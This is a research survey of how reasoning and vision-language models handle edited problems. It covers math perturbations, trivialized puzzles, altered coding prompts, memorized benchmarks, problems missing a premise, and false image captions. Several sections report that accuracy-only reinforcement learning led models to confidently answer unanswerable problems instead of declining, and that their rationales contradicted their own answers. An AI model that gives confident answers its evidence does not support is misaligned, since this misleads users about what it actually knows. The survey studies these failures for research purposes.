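| Model | Originals | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.27% | 94.98% | 78.49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.47% | 91.04% | 78.14% |
| GPT-4o | 67.03% | 62.01% | 39.43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.52% | 58.42% | 38.71% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.78% | 51.61% | 27.24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.56% | 31.54% | 10.04% |

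Huang and colleagues highlight falls of 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking between simple and hard edits. Measured from the originals, the falls are 15.8 and 14.3 points. Simple edits made almost no difference for either model.

The two models trained for long reasoning were also more robust than the others in the table. By the formula given earlier, o1-mini solved at least 77% of the hard edits whose originals it solved, while Llama-3.1-8B solved at most 27%. But the benchmark did not test any model both before and after reinforcement learning, so these scores cannot show what the training contributed.

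### Whether a hard edit is only a harder problem

A model could fail a hard edit in *MATH-Perturb* because it keeps using the old method or because the new problem is more difficult. Annotators were instructed to produce problems that need harder skills, and Huang and colleagues accept that the hard set is more difficult. The accuracy drop alone therefore cannot show that a model is brittle.

Huang and colleagues examined 20 of o1-mini's errors on hard edits and attributed 40% to memorized methods or goals. If that share held across all 60 hard edits the model got wrong, memorization would account for about 24 errors, or 9 points of accuracy, and greater difficulty and ordinary mistakes would account for the rest. But with only 20 errors examined, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 65%.

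Some of these errors are slight. One original problem asks for all integers n for which ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. The hard edit changes the equation to ⌊n²/9⌋ − ⌊n/3⌋² = 2 and asks for only the smallest n. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini correctly found the solutions 10 and 13 but gave both, as the original question required, instead of only 10.

Of the 279 original problems, 164 come from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. If models were mainly misapplying methods memorized from training problems, we would expect accuracy to fall more on the first group. But from originals to hard edits, accuracy fell more on the training problems for nine of the 18 models and more on the test problems for the other nine. This is weak evidence against memorization, because both sets have been public for years and a model may have trained on either.

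Memorization is easier to see in MetaMath-13B, an older open model. Simple edits cut its accuracy from 32% to 7% on problems from the training split but raised it from 5% to 8% on problems from the test split.

Huang and colleagues also placed the original problem and its solution in the prompt before the edited one. This corrected 24–40% of the large commercial models' earlier errors on hard edits, but it also introduced new errors that offset most of the benefit. Most models gained less than 5 points. A familiar solution may therefore mislead a model even when it contains useful mathematics, although some of the new errors may be noise.

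### Puzzles made easier

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, answered the objection about difficulty by editing well-known puzzles to make them trivial. In Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, each pair of rabbits produces another pair every month once it matures. In the edited version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. One reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and calculated the Fibonacci sequence anyway.

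The test has 80 edited puzzles, and each model answered every puzzle 16 times. The first four rows compare one model with its long thinking off and on, and the last two compare an ordinary model with a related reasoning model.

| Model | Without long thinking | With long thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |
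| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% |

Jang and colleagues present this rigidity as a limitation of reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, but acknowledge that they did not examine which part of the training causes it. The table provides little evidence that the training is responsible. All the large gaps occur in models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, so they measure the effect of writing a long rationale. In the two pairs of separate models, where training differs, the reasoning model scored 3 points lower in one pair and 8 points higher in the other. Both differences could be due to chance, given standard errors of about 4 points per score, and neither ordinary model is the exact model from which its reasoning partner was trained.

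Thinking made performance worse here, whereas de Haan and colleagues found that Claude did better on altered psychological tests with thinking on. A long rationale gives a model more chances to take into account a detail such as Jake having packed the box himself, but also more chances to dismiss a plain statement that the rabbits are infertile.

Jang and colleagues tested this by cutting short Qwen3-32B's thinking on 34 problems from the AIME, an American school competition. They had added to each problem an unusual condition that changes the solution.

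| Qwen3-32B | Original AIME problems | Edited AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full thinking | 72.8% | 29.6% |
| Thinking cut off after 2,000 tokens | 28.7% | 51.5% |

With little thinking, the model scored higher on the edited problems than on the originals. More thinking raised its accuracy on the originals by 44 points and lowered it on the edited problems by 22. Greater difficulty cannot explain this fall, because the edited problems were easier for the model when it thought little. The result is less clear for 50 edited MATH problems, where cutting the thinking short raised accuracy from 30.6% to 42.0%, still well below the 68.0% on the originals. Both sets are small, and the 22-point fall is only about two standard errors if we treat the two conditions as independent.

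It is sometimes reasonable for a model to suspect a typing error in a strange problem. Jang and colleagues tried three prompts stating that the problem had no typing errors and that the model must follow it. Accuracy on the AIME edits rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.6%, so distrust of the wording seems to explain some of the failures but not most.

### Newer models

Huang and colleagues later added more models to their leaderboard, including DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from early 2025. Evidence about later models comes from tests that are only partly comparable. *RIDE* (2025) tested 23 models, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, on rewritten problems from two school competitions. Commercial models generally lost a smaller share of their accuracy than open ones. However, *RIDE* rewrote the problems to make them harder, so this result is even weaker evidence about habit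 than the results on the hard edits in *MATH-Perturb*.

*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) did not change the questions but gave models part of a worked solution containing a mathematical error. A robust model should notice the error and still reach the right answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 18%, with GPT-4o-mini dropping from 98% to 73%. GPT-5.2 lost only 7%, Qwen3-235B fell from 99% to 96%, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from 97% to 98%. Newer and larger models thus seem fairly good at rejecting a faulty step, but this is a different skill from accepting an unusual condition. A model could reject the faulty step because it knows the standard method well.

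### One changed word in a programming problem

The programming problems that Ismailov and Asanova edited come from LeetCode, a practice website, so models may well know the usual solutions. They applied one kind of edit up to ten times in a row and collected 11,853 programs from six models.

Descriptive function names can reveal the task, so they also ran a version of each edit with a neutral word in place of the name.

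| Edit | Passed the original tests, function name kept | Passed the original tests, function name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 85% | 65% |
| Replacing common words with obscure technical terms | 56% | 46% |
| Swapping decisive words, such as "max" for "min" | 46% | 34% |

The last row is the most worrying because these edits change the right answer. However, keeping the original name makes the prompt contradict itself. If a function is called maxProfit and the text asks for the minimum, a programmer might well trust the name. The 34% result with the name hidden is therefore better evidence that models answer from habit, although they could still recognize the problem from the rest of the starter code.

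These figures also average over one to ten successive swaps. The pass rate of most ordinary models had fallen below 30% by the tenth swap, so it must have been above average after the first few. After the lightest edit, a single changed word, models were probably more likely to repeat the old solution than the 46% and 34% indicate.

When an edit replaces a technical term, the original program may still be correct. One problem asks for the number of segments in a string, where a segment is an unbroken run of characters other than spaces. The edits replace "characters" with "glyphs", "phonemes" and other terms. All six models kept splitting the text at spaces, which Ismailov and Asanova count as a failure to adapt. But it is hard to say what else a program should do with a string of "non-space phonemes", so the edit has no clear effect on the right answer and does not meet the definition of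 a light counterfactual edit.

The deletion result also needs a correction. Ismailov and Asanova write that models passed 85% of the time even after losing 90% of the prompt, but their method, as described, would remove only 65%. Each step deletes 10% of the remaining words, so ten steps leave 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the text. The models also had to return code and could not ask what was missing, so it is hard to call a correct guess a fault.

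The paper's summary describes models marketed for reasoning as less sensitive to changes of meaning than ordinary models. The reasoning models were tested only with function names hidden. In that condition, they passed the original tests more often than the ordinary models did, by 4.0 points after edits involving technical terms and by 1.6 points after word swaps. Only the 4.0-point difference was significant, and it comes from the edits whose right answer is unclear. The deletion figures cover only the three ordinary models.

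The reasoning models' rationales changed more than their programs. After edits to technical terms, more than half of the rationales that changed noticeably still led to code that passed the original tests. As in the work by Yu and colleagues, a rationale can discuss the prompt even when the answer does not depend on it.

### Memorized test problems

A model may repeat an old solution because it has memorized the problem. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for this by giving models the beginning of a problem and letting them continue. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", which could begin many different questions, Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and then gave the correct answer, 7.

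The table shows how often models reproduced the last 40% of a problem exactly after receiving the first 60%.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of incomplete problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. It scored 2.0% on the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which was released after the model. This difference is strong evidence that the Qwen2.5 models were trained on MATH-500 problems.

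Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the same family, with rewards assigned at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose markedly. Rewarding a common wrong answer also helped. Neither reward did much for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and in some cases they made it worse. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the gain from it had to come from something the model already had.

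Much of the apparent gain from training on MATH-500 comes from getting used to the template that marks the turns of a conversation, since the untrained model does much better without it. Wu and colleagues trace the rest to the limit that GRPO sets on the size of each update. With a typical limit of 20%, a token that had a probability of 0.5 may move between 0.4 and 0.6. Under random rewards, the pushes up and down cancel inside that range, and tokens that move outside it get pulled back. A token that had a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it gets pulled up if it falls below 0.68 but never pulled down. On average, random rewards therefore make likely tokens more likely, including those that make up a memorized answer.

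To test training without memorized problems, Wu and colleagues generated long sums with random numbers, fractions and powers. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily on these sums, random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that memorization explains the strange gains on MATH-500. The comparison is imperfect because the sums call for different skills and the correct reward on them gave partial credit for close answers, but the result agrees with the completion test.

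### What memorization does to measured stability

Memorizing more answers can make a model look more brittle even when it handles edits as well as before. Suppose a model can work out 60% of a set of problems and recalls the answers to another 10%. It scores 70% on the originals and 60% once the numbers change. If training only raises the share it recalls to 20%, it scores 80% on the originals and still 60% on the edited problems, so the drop in accuracy doubles from 10 points to 20.

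Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on MATH and found that training on the official training problems worked as well as training directly on the test problems, with the 7-billion-parameter model scoring 74.04% and 74.00% on the test. They argue that leaked test problems don't explain this result, because both trained models beat the starting model. That argument fails because, as the random-reward experiments showed, training can raise the score on leaked problems without teaching the model anything. A better argument is that the two scores were also nearly equal for Llama-3-8B (43.75% and 43.82%), which comes from a family with little sign of having memorized MATH.

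Still, a model that can recite a problem does not necessarily depend on reciting it. When Huang and colleagues made simple edits that made memorized answers wrong, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct lost only 7 points. It lost another 24 on the hard edits. This is not exactly the model that completed over half of MATH-500, but the results suggest that memorized answers account for much less of its drop than unsuitable methods and harder problems do.

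### Changed numbers before and after training

Two sets of results compare models with and without reinforcement learning on problems with changed numbers. One uses GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K-style school problems into templates and fills them with new names and quantities. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) notes that models often do worse on these versions than on the original problems, a sign that they have memorized some of the originals.

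*Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (2026) reports that PPO on its basic training set raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 85.37% to 87.04% on GSM8K and from 80.80% to 85.04% on GSM-Symbolic, a collection of altered GSM8K problems. The gap between the two shrank from 4.6 points to 2.0. On GSM-Plus, another such collection, accuracy rose from 62.50% to 67.25%. Reinforcement learning therefore helped more on the altered problems than on the originals. We would expect the reverse if it had mainly strengthened memory. GRPO on the same training set left every score unchanged, so that run is uninformative, but GRPO on newly generated problems also narrowed the gap. GSM-Symbolic uses only some of GSM8K's problems, so the gap does not come from comparing each original with its altered version.

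*VAR-MATH* (2025) replaced the fixed numbers in competition problems with several alternatives. On AIME 2025, the score of Qwen2.5-32B fell by 21.2%, while the scores of two models trained from it with reinforcement learning, DAPO-Qwen-32B and SRPO-Qwen-32B, fell by 13.5% and 4.6%. The paper warns that reinforcement learning may reinforce memorization and narrow rules of thumb, but both trained models were more stable than the original in this comparison. Memorization is an unlikely cause of these drops, since the smaller Qwen2.5 models could not complete any AIME 2025 problem when given the first 60% of its text. The competition has only 30 problems, so chance could account for some of the differences.

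## Problems from which a needed premise has been deleted

The problems with changed numbers all still had answers, but a problem missing a needed premise has none, and the right response is to say that it can't be answered. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) compared four models before and after reinforcement learning with an accuracy-only reward and found that all four gave this response less often afterward.

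### How a problem loses its answer

Song and colleagues began with DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition problems with known answers, and had o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, rewrite some of them so that nobody could answer them. This is one pair, slightly reworded:

| Version | Problem | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Someone writes a set of consecutive positive integers beginning with 1 on a blackboard and erases one number. The average of the rest is 35 7/17. Which number is gone? | 7 |
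| Premise-deleting edit | The same problem without "beginning with 1" | The problem does not give enough information |

In the original problem, the numbers must run from 1 to 69, and the erased number is 7. The full set adds up to 2,415, so the remaining numbers average 2,408 ÷ 68, or 35 7/17. Without the three words that set the starting number at 1, the numbers from 27 to 44 with 37 erased also give this average. A model trained in the usual way answered 37. Its arithmetic was correct, but it assumed that there were 18 numbers, which the problem does not state.

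Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, give a definition that covers this case. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to question Q that follow from the premises P. Removing premise p creates a missing-premise problem if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P without p, Q)| ≠ 1

Here the set of answers grows from {7} to one that includes both 7 and 37.

Only some of o3-mini's rewrites delete a premise. Others make a condition vague or contradictory, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question itself. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the rewrites and judged about 87% correct, though their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). One of the paper's examples is doubtful. It says that the hands of a clock form an angle at 2:15 and asks for "the previous angle",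 which most readers would take to mean the usual 22.5 degrees. The test set is more reliable because people verified all 246 of its problems.

### Refusals before and after training

Song and colleagues trained each model with PPO for 200 steps. Every question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Besides their own test set, they tested the models on 600 school word problems from UMWP that people had labelled unanswerable, and on 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens live.

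Before training, the models declined between 0 and 20% of the time on average over the three tests. Afterwards the rates were as follows:

| Model after accuracy-only training | UMWP | Song and colleagues' test set | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a refusal rate of 30% on UMWP. Song and colleagues report that training can reduce refusals by more than 80%, which must be a relative reduction, since no model's average refusal rate started above 20%. The models already answered most of the unanswerable problems before training, and training eliminated most of their refusals.

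The scoring may exaggerate the loss. A response counted as a refusal only if the exact words "I don't know" appeared in the box for the final answer. A response that explained what was missing but left the box empty, or put "no unique solution" in it, would have counted as an answer. Training on thousands of problems whose boxed answers are numbers could make a model less likely to use the required phrase without making it less likely to point out the missing premise.

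### Why a guess pays

Suppose every training problem has an answer and a model's guesses on the hard ones are right 10% of the time. A guess on a hard problem then gets an average reward of 0.1, while a refusal gets 0 because it never matches the answer key.

Suppose GRPO samples ten responses to a hard problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and gets one lucky guess, seven wrong guesses and two refusals. The mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the lucky guess has an advantage of +3, while each wrong guess and each refusal has −0.33. The advantages of the eight guesses add up to +0.67, and those of the two refusals add up to −0.67. If all the guesses had been wrong, every reward would have been 0 and the update would have favoured neither guessing nor refusing. Training therefore favours guessing over refusing on some problems and never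 favours refusing.

The effect has the same direction under PPO. It extends to unanswerable problems, even though the training set contains none, because the same weights produce the responses to answerable and unanswerable problems.

A different reward could remove the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer scored −1, a guess with a 10% chance of being right would score 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, and refusing would score higher than guessing whenever the chance of being right was below one half.

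Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same problems would also use examples with no refusals, and would make answers more probable on every problem. Song and colleagues did not train an SFT model for comparison, so their experiment shows that accuracy-only reinforcement learning reduced refusals, but not that it reduced them more than SFT would have.

### Adding unanswerable problems to the training set

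They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for declining to answer them. Declining an answerable problem still earned 0. The last column of the table shows the average change in accuracy, compared with accuracy-only training, across five tests of ordinary mathematics.

| Model after training with 10% unanswerable problems | UMWP | Song and colleagues' test set | SelfAware | Ordinary mathematics |
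|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 73% | 94% | −2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85% | 90% | 99% | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 4% | 1% | 35% | −2.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79% | 75% | 70% | −2.0 points |

Three of the models went from almost never declining to answer to declining at least 70% of the time. The largest drops in accuracy were on AMC23, at 3 to 10 points, but that competition has only 40 problems, so 10 points is four problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fall from 90% to 85% on GSM8K is better established because that test has over 1,300 problems.

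With 1% of unanswerable problems, refusal rates stayed low. The incentive to guess can explain why. Suppose that a model can solve half of the answerable problems and that its guesses on the other half are right 10% of the time. Suppose also that it cannot tell a problem with a missing premise from one that is merely too hard. Out of 100 training problems, it gets stuck on these:

| Unanswerable problems in 100 | Hard but answerable | Average reward for guessing when stuck | Average reward for refusing when stuck |
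|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 0.098 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.082 | 0.18 |

Guessing still scores higher when one problem in 100 is unanswerable, but refusing scores higher when ten are, even though most of the problems on which the model gets stuck have an answer. By refusing, the model would lose 4.5 lucky guesses on the 90 answerable problems, which would lower its accuracy on them by 5 points. Accuracy fell by about that much in several of the tests.

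A model can thus learn to decline without learning to notice that a premise is missing. Song and colleagues argue that their models reason about what they do not know, because the refusals learned in mathematics carried over to the factual questions in SelfAware. That evidence is weak, because all the tests with answerable questions were mathematical. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100% on SelfAware. The results on UMWP are more convincing, because the two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models declined over 80% of its unanswerable word problems and still solved at least 85% of the ordinary ones in GSM8K.

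Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed a larger share of unanswerable training problems to learn to refuse. Its average refusal rate was about 15% when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable and about 90% when 30% were. It may have sampled too few refusals at first for the reward to reinforce. Larger shares also reduced accuracy on ordinary problems more. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

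Many incomplete problems have a more useful reply than "I don't know." On the blackboard problem, a good tutor might ask where the numbers start, or say that the answer is 7 if they start at 1. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) argues that a single reward for the final answer cannot specify which response is wanted. It uses reinforcement learning with a ranking that puts asking first, a conditional answer second and declining third, and it penalizes answers that rest on unsupported assumptions.

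### Rationales that notice the gap

A model that answers an incomplete problem may have failed to detect the gap, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Fan and colleagues looked for expressions of doubt in the rationales. They removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and checked by hand that the results were unanswerable. One original problem gives the number of sprints James runs, how often he runs them and how long each one is, and asks for his weekly distance. If any one of these numbers is missing, the distance can't be calculated.

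| Model | Declined incomplete problems | Average length, complete problems | Average length, incomplete problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 212 tokens | 202 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 246 | 219 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 348 | 838 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 384 | 1,516 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 1,226 | 3,246 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 24.6% | 519 | 2,302 |

Each of these models declined fewer than 2% of the complete problems, so the models that declined incomplete problems more often were not simply more reluctant to answer. Most of the reasoning models wrote far more on incomplete problems and declined them less often than the ordinary models did, although o1 did best.

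In 95.5% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt in its rationale that the problem was solvable, on average by the second step. It declined to answer 16.5% of the problems. GPT-4o judged the rationales and counted any step containing suspicion, and long rationales contain many passing doubts. The 95.5% figure would be easier to interpret alongside the same count for complete problems.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, checked whether models explicitly recognized that something was missing or ambiguous. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking did so in 52.9% of cases and declined to answer in 21.1%. By this count, the model failed to recognize the problem in about 60% of the failures, and in the rest it recognized the problem but still answered.

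The incentive to guess could produce this behaviour. If every training problem is answerable, any suspicion of a missing premise is mistaken, and a rationale that raises one is rewarded only if it goes on to dismiss it and reach an answer. Neither team tested this explanation. Fan and colleagues suspect instead that reinforcement learning without adequate limits on length leads to excessive reasoning, which other models then learn from the trained model's outputs.

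A model can learn to answer incomplete problems at greater length, and to refuse them less often, by imitating another model. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on only 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to incomplete formulas had both effects. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B also learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs by supervised fine-tuning, so its low refusal rate in the table does not come from reinforcement training of its own.

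### Newer models and their starting points

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. It uses 500 questions from a set that pairs GSM8K problems with versions missing one variable, and 500 from a broader benchmark that also covers false premises and questions with no known answer. The prompt warned the models that information might be missing.

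The reasoning models were better at answering than at declining, while the ordinary models tended to be better at declining. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning for reasoning caused the difference. But the gap between a model's two scores also grows when the model only gets better at answering. The models in each pair are related, but the reasoning model was not necessarily trained from the ordinary one. In one pair, the reasoning model is another that was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

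They also found that the rationales identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their length. For comparison, they gave similar questions to people and analysed responses from 83 participants, who took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

Gu and colleagues do compare models with their own starting points. One is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B:

| Treatment | Noticed the gap | Declined | Correct on complete problems |
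|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| Prompt to check for missing information first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| GRPO with a reward for declining | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% |
| Training to judge answerability before solving | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |

The prompt worked as well as GRPO on incomplete problems. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, it raised refusals from 21.1% to 65.8%, while GRPO raised them to 63.6%. Since the prompt changes no weights, much of the ability to decline must already have been present.

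The last treatment combines SFT and GRPO to train the model to state whether a problem is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it judges the problem unanswerable. This nearly eliminated cases in which the model noticed the missing premise but answered anyway. It also made the model decline or otherwise fail to answer 7.6% of the complete problems, all of which it had answered before.

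Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four smaller reasoning models with a reward that penalizes further reasoning once the rationale shows whether information is missing. Abstention improved by an average of 14.7% and rationales became 44% shorter, with little loss on answerable questions.

Both of these before-and-after comparisons start from models that had already learned to reason, and both reward the model for declining to answer. They show that further training can repair the fault, but not whether an accuracy-only reward caused it in these newer models. The before-and-after evidence on accuracy-only rewards still comes from Song and colleagues' four Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models.

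## Vision-language models given misleading text or reworded questions

A text-only problem that loses a needed premise has no right answer, because the prompt was the only source of that information. A vision-language model also receives an image. If the question is how many chairs a photograph shows, the photograph determines the right answer, and a false sentence in the prompt can't change it. Experimenters can therefore add to the text or reword it without changing the right answer.

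### False captions and false starts

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, added misleading text to questions about counting, position and distance. For most questions, a program picked one of the wrong options at random and built two pieces of text around it. Take the question of how many chairs are in an image, with the options 1, 2, 5 and 3:

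| Addition | Where it goes | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| False caption | Before the question | "This is an image with five chairs." |
| False start | At the beginning of the model's rationale | A restatement of the question, then the claim that the image shows five chairs |

They tested five public models, all trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, on five sets of questions. Both additions substantially lowered accuracy. The empty caption "This is an image." made little difference, and a correct caption raised accuracy, so the models were responding to the caption's content and not just to extra text.

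A disclaimer such as "But I could be wrong" recovered some of the accuracy lost to a false caption, but also removed some of the gain from a correct one. It is reasonable to give a caption less weight when its author expresses doubt, though Zhao and colleagues take this result as a sign of poor calibration. It is more worrying that the caption had so much influence on questions that the image could settle.

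The five models are weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, because several had supervised fine-tuning first and their training had not made them better at these tasks. On ordinary prompts, the starting model averaged 72.4% over the five sets, and the trained models averaged between 68.7% and 72.3%.

A smaller test with misleading text includes the starting model. The model must draw a box around an object the prompt describes, and a false caption places an object on the wrong side of the image. Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes, divided by the total area they cover.

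| Model | Boxes with at least 50% overlap, no caption | Relative loss of overlap with a false caption |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct (starting model) | 86.4% | 6% |
| VLAA-Thinker | 86.1% | 6% |
| Vision-R1 | 62.4% | 13% |
| SpaceR | 75.6% | 39% |
| Video-R1 | 49.7% | 52% |

One trained model was as robust as the starting model, and the others were less robust, two by a wide margin. Three of them had also become worse at the task without any caption. But further training can make a model more robust. A false caption reduced the overlap of another model, InternVL3-8B, by 20%, and reduced that of SenseNova-SI, which developers trained from InternVL3-8B, by only 2%.

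Some of the loss may have little to do with the models following the caption. Video-R1's box moved towards the false side in 70% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random movement. SpaceR lost 80% of its overlap after a false start, but its box moved towards the false side only 45% of the time, so the added text seems to have disrupted its answers more than it steered them.

### When a model should believe a caption

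A harmless rewording gives a model no reason to change its answer, whereas a caption is evidence, even if it turns out to be false. Suppose a model using only the image picks the right one of four options 70% of the time, and captions are right 95% of the time. Suppose also that the errors of each are independent and fall evenly on the three wrong options. When the image and the caption point to different options, the odds that the image reading is right rather than the caption are

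(0.70 × 0.05 ÷ 3) : (0.95 × 0.30 ÷ 3), or about 1 to 8

When an image and its caption conflict, a model that often misreads images should follow the caption if captions are usually right. If the model read images correctly 70% of the time and captions were right only half the time, the odds would be 7 to 3 in favour of the image. If the model read images correctly 99% of the time and captions were right 95% of the time, the odds would be about 5 to 1 in favour of the image. A test in which every caption is false therefore penalizes following captions, which could work well in ordinary use, and it penalizes models with poor perception most.

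Sometimes a model reads the image correctly and still gives the answer stated in the caption. One prompt stated that an image had zero bananas and asked how many there were. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four, noted the contradiction, treated the statement as a premise of the puzzle, and answered zero. On a similar question about a cat and its reflection, it answered from the image. An instruction to answer from the image alone would have removed this ambiguity.

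The four commercial models in the study (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) lost less accuracy than the public models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most robust. The comparison is less direct for false starts, because Zhao and colleagues could insert the false text into the public models' rationales but could only tell the commercial models to begin theirs with it.

They also added an "I'm not sure" option to check whether the public models failed only because they had to choose an answer. With a false caption, the models chose this option between 0.3% and 10% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell slightly. As with the problems missing a premise, giving models a way to decline was not enough to make them use it.

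### Accuracy and agreement during training

Zhao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct themselves, using GRPO with eight responses per question. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.1 for the right format alone, and 0 otherwise. They tested the checkpoints to follow changes that a comparison of finished models would miss.

The first run used 32,000 questions about spatial relations and 15,000 about counting. The second added 2,100 geometry problems to these. The third used the same questions as the second but altered 40% of the spatial and counting prompts, with equal shares of false captions, correct captions, false starts and correct starts. The correct versions were meant to keep the model from learning to distrust every caption.

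| Measure | Ordinary prompts only | 40% of spatial and counting prompts altered |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Rose | Rose to a similar level |
| Accuracy with a false caption | Rose, but stayed well below accuracy on ordinary prompts | Rose almost to the level on ordinary prompts |
| Accuracy with a false start | Rose | Rose, but the altered prompts helped less here |
| Agreement between rationale and answer | Generally fell | Generally fell |

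According to the paper's abstract, reinforcement learning can erode robustness to changes in context. Across the checkpoints, however, accuracy rose during training even on prompts with misleading text. The accuracy drop caused by misleading text could still have widened if accuracy on ordinary prompts rose faster.

Agreement between rationales and answers deteriorated. A language model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the conclusion of each rationale matched the answer that followed. Zhao and colleagues call this faithfulness, but note that it doesn't test whether the rationale produced the answer. Their curves show the share of responses that were both correct and consistent. If accuracy rose from 70% to 80% while this share fell from 65% to 60%, for example, the proportion of correct answers that contradict their own rationale would grow from 7% to 25%.

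In one response, the model counted one curtain in its rationale but selected the correct option, two. Scoring only accuracy gives this response full reward, so the update makes the model more likely to pair the wrong count with the right answer. That could explain why agreement between rationales and answers fell rather than staying flat.

The answers may not have depended much on the rationales. When Zhao and colleagues had the five public models answer without a rationale, accuracy changed by between −2.3 and +6.2 points across the five question sets, and one model, ViGoRL-Spatial, improved on all of them. This resembles Yu and colleagues' finding that a model's answer is often settled before it writes its reasons.

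The judge was fairly reliable, agreeing with the majority of three human raters on 91.8% of 600 responses from two of the public models. The judge found a mismatch between rationale and answer in 35% of responses, compared with 29% for the raters, so it somewhat overstates the problem. But a constant bias wouldn't make agreement between rationale and answer fall during training. Random seeds are a greater source of uncertainty, because results sometimes varied more between seeds than between training sets. The general fall in agreement is therefore better supported than any ranking of the three runs.

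### Why accuracy and agreement did not recover together

Adding altered prompts to the training set largely solved the problem of false captions, as expected, since trusting the text gives the wrong answer on some of the training prompts. Agreement on these prompts was also better than in the other runs, but it still diverged from accuracy.

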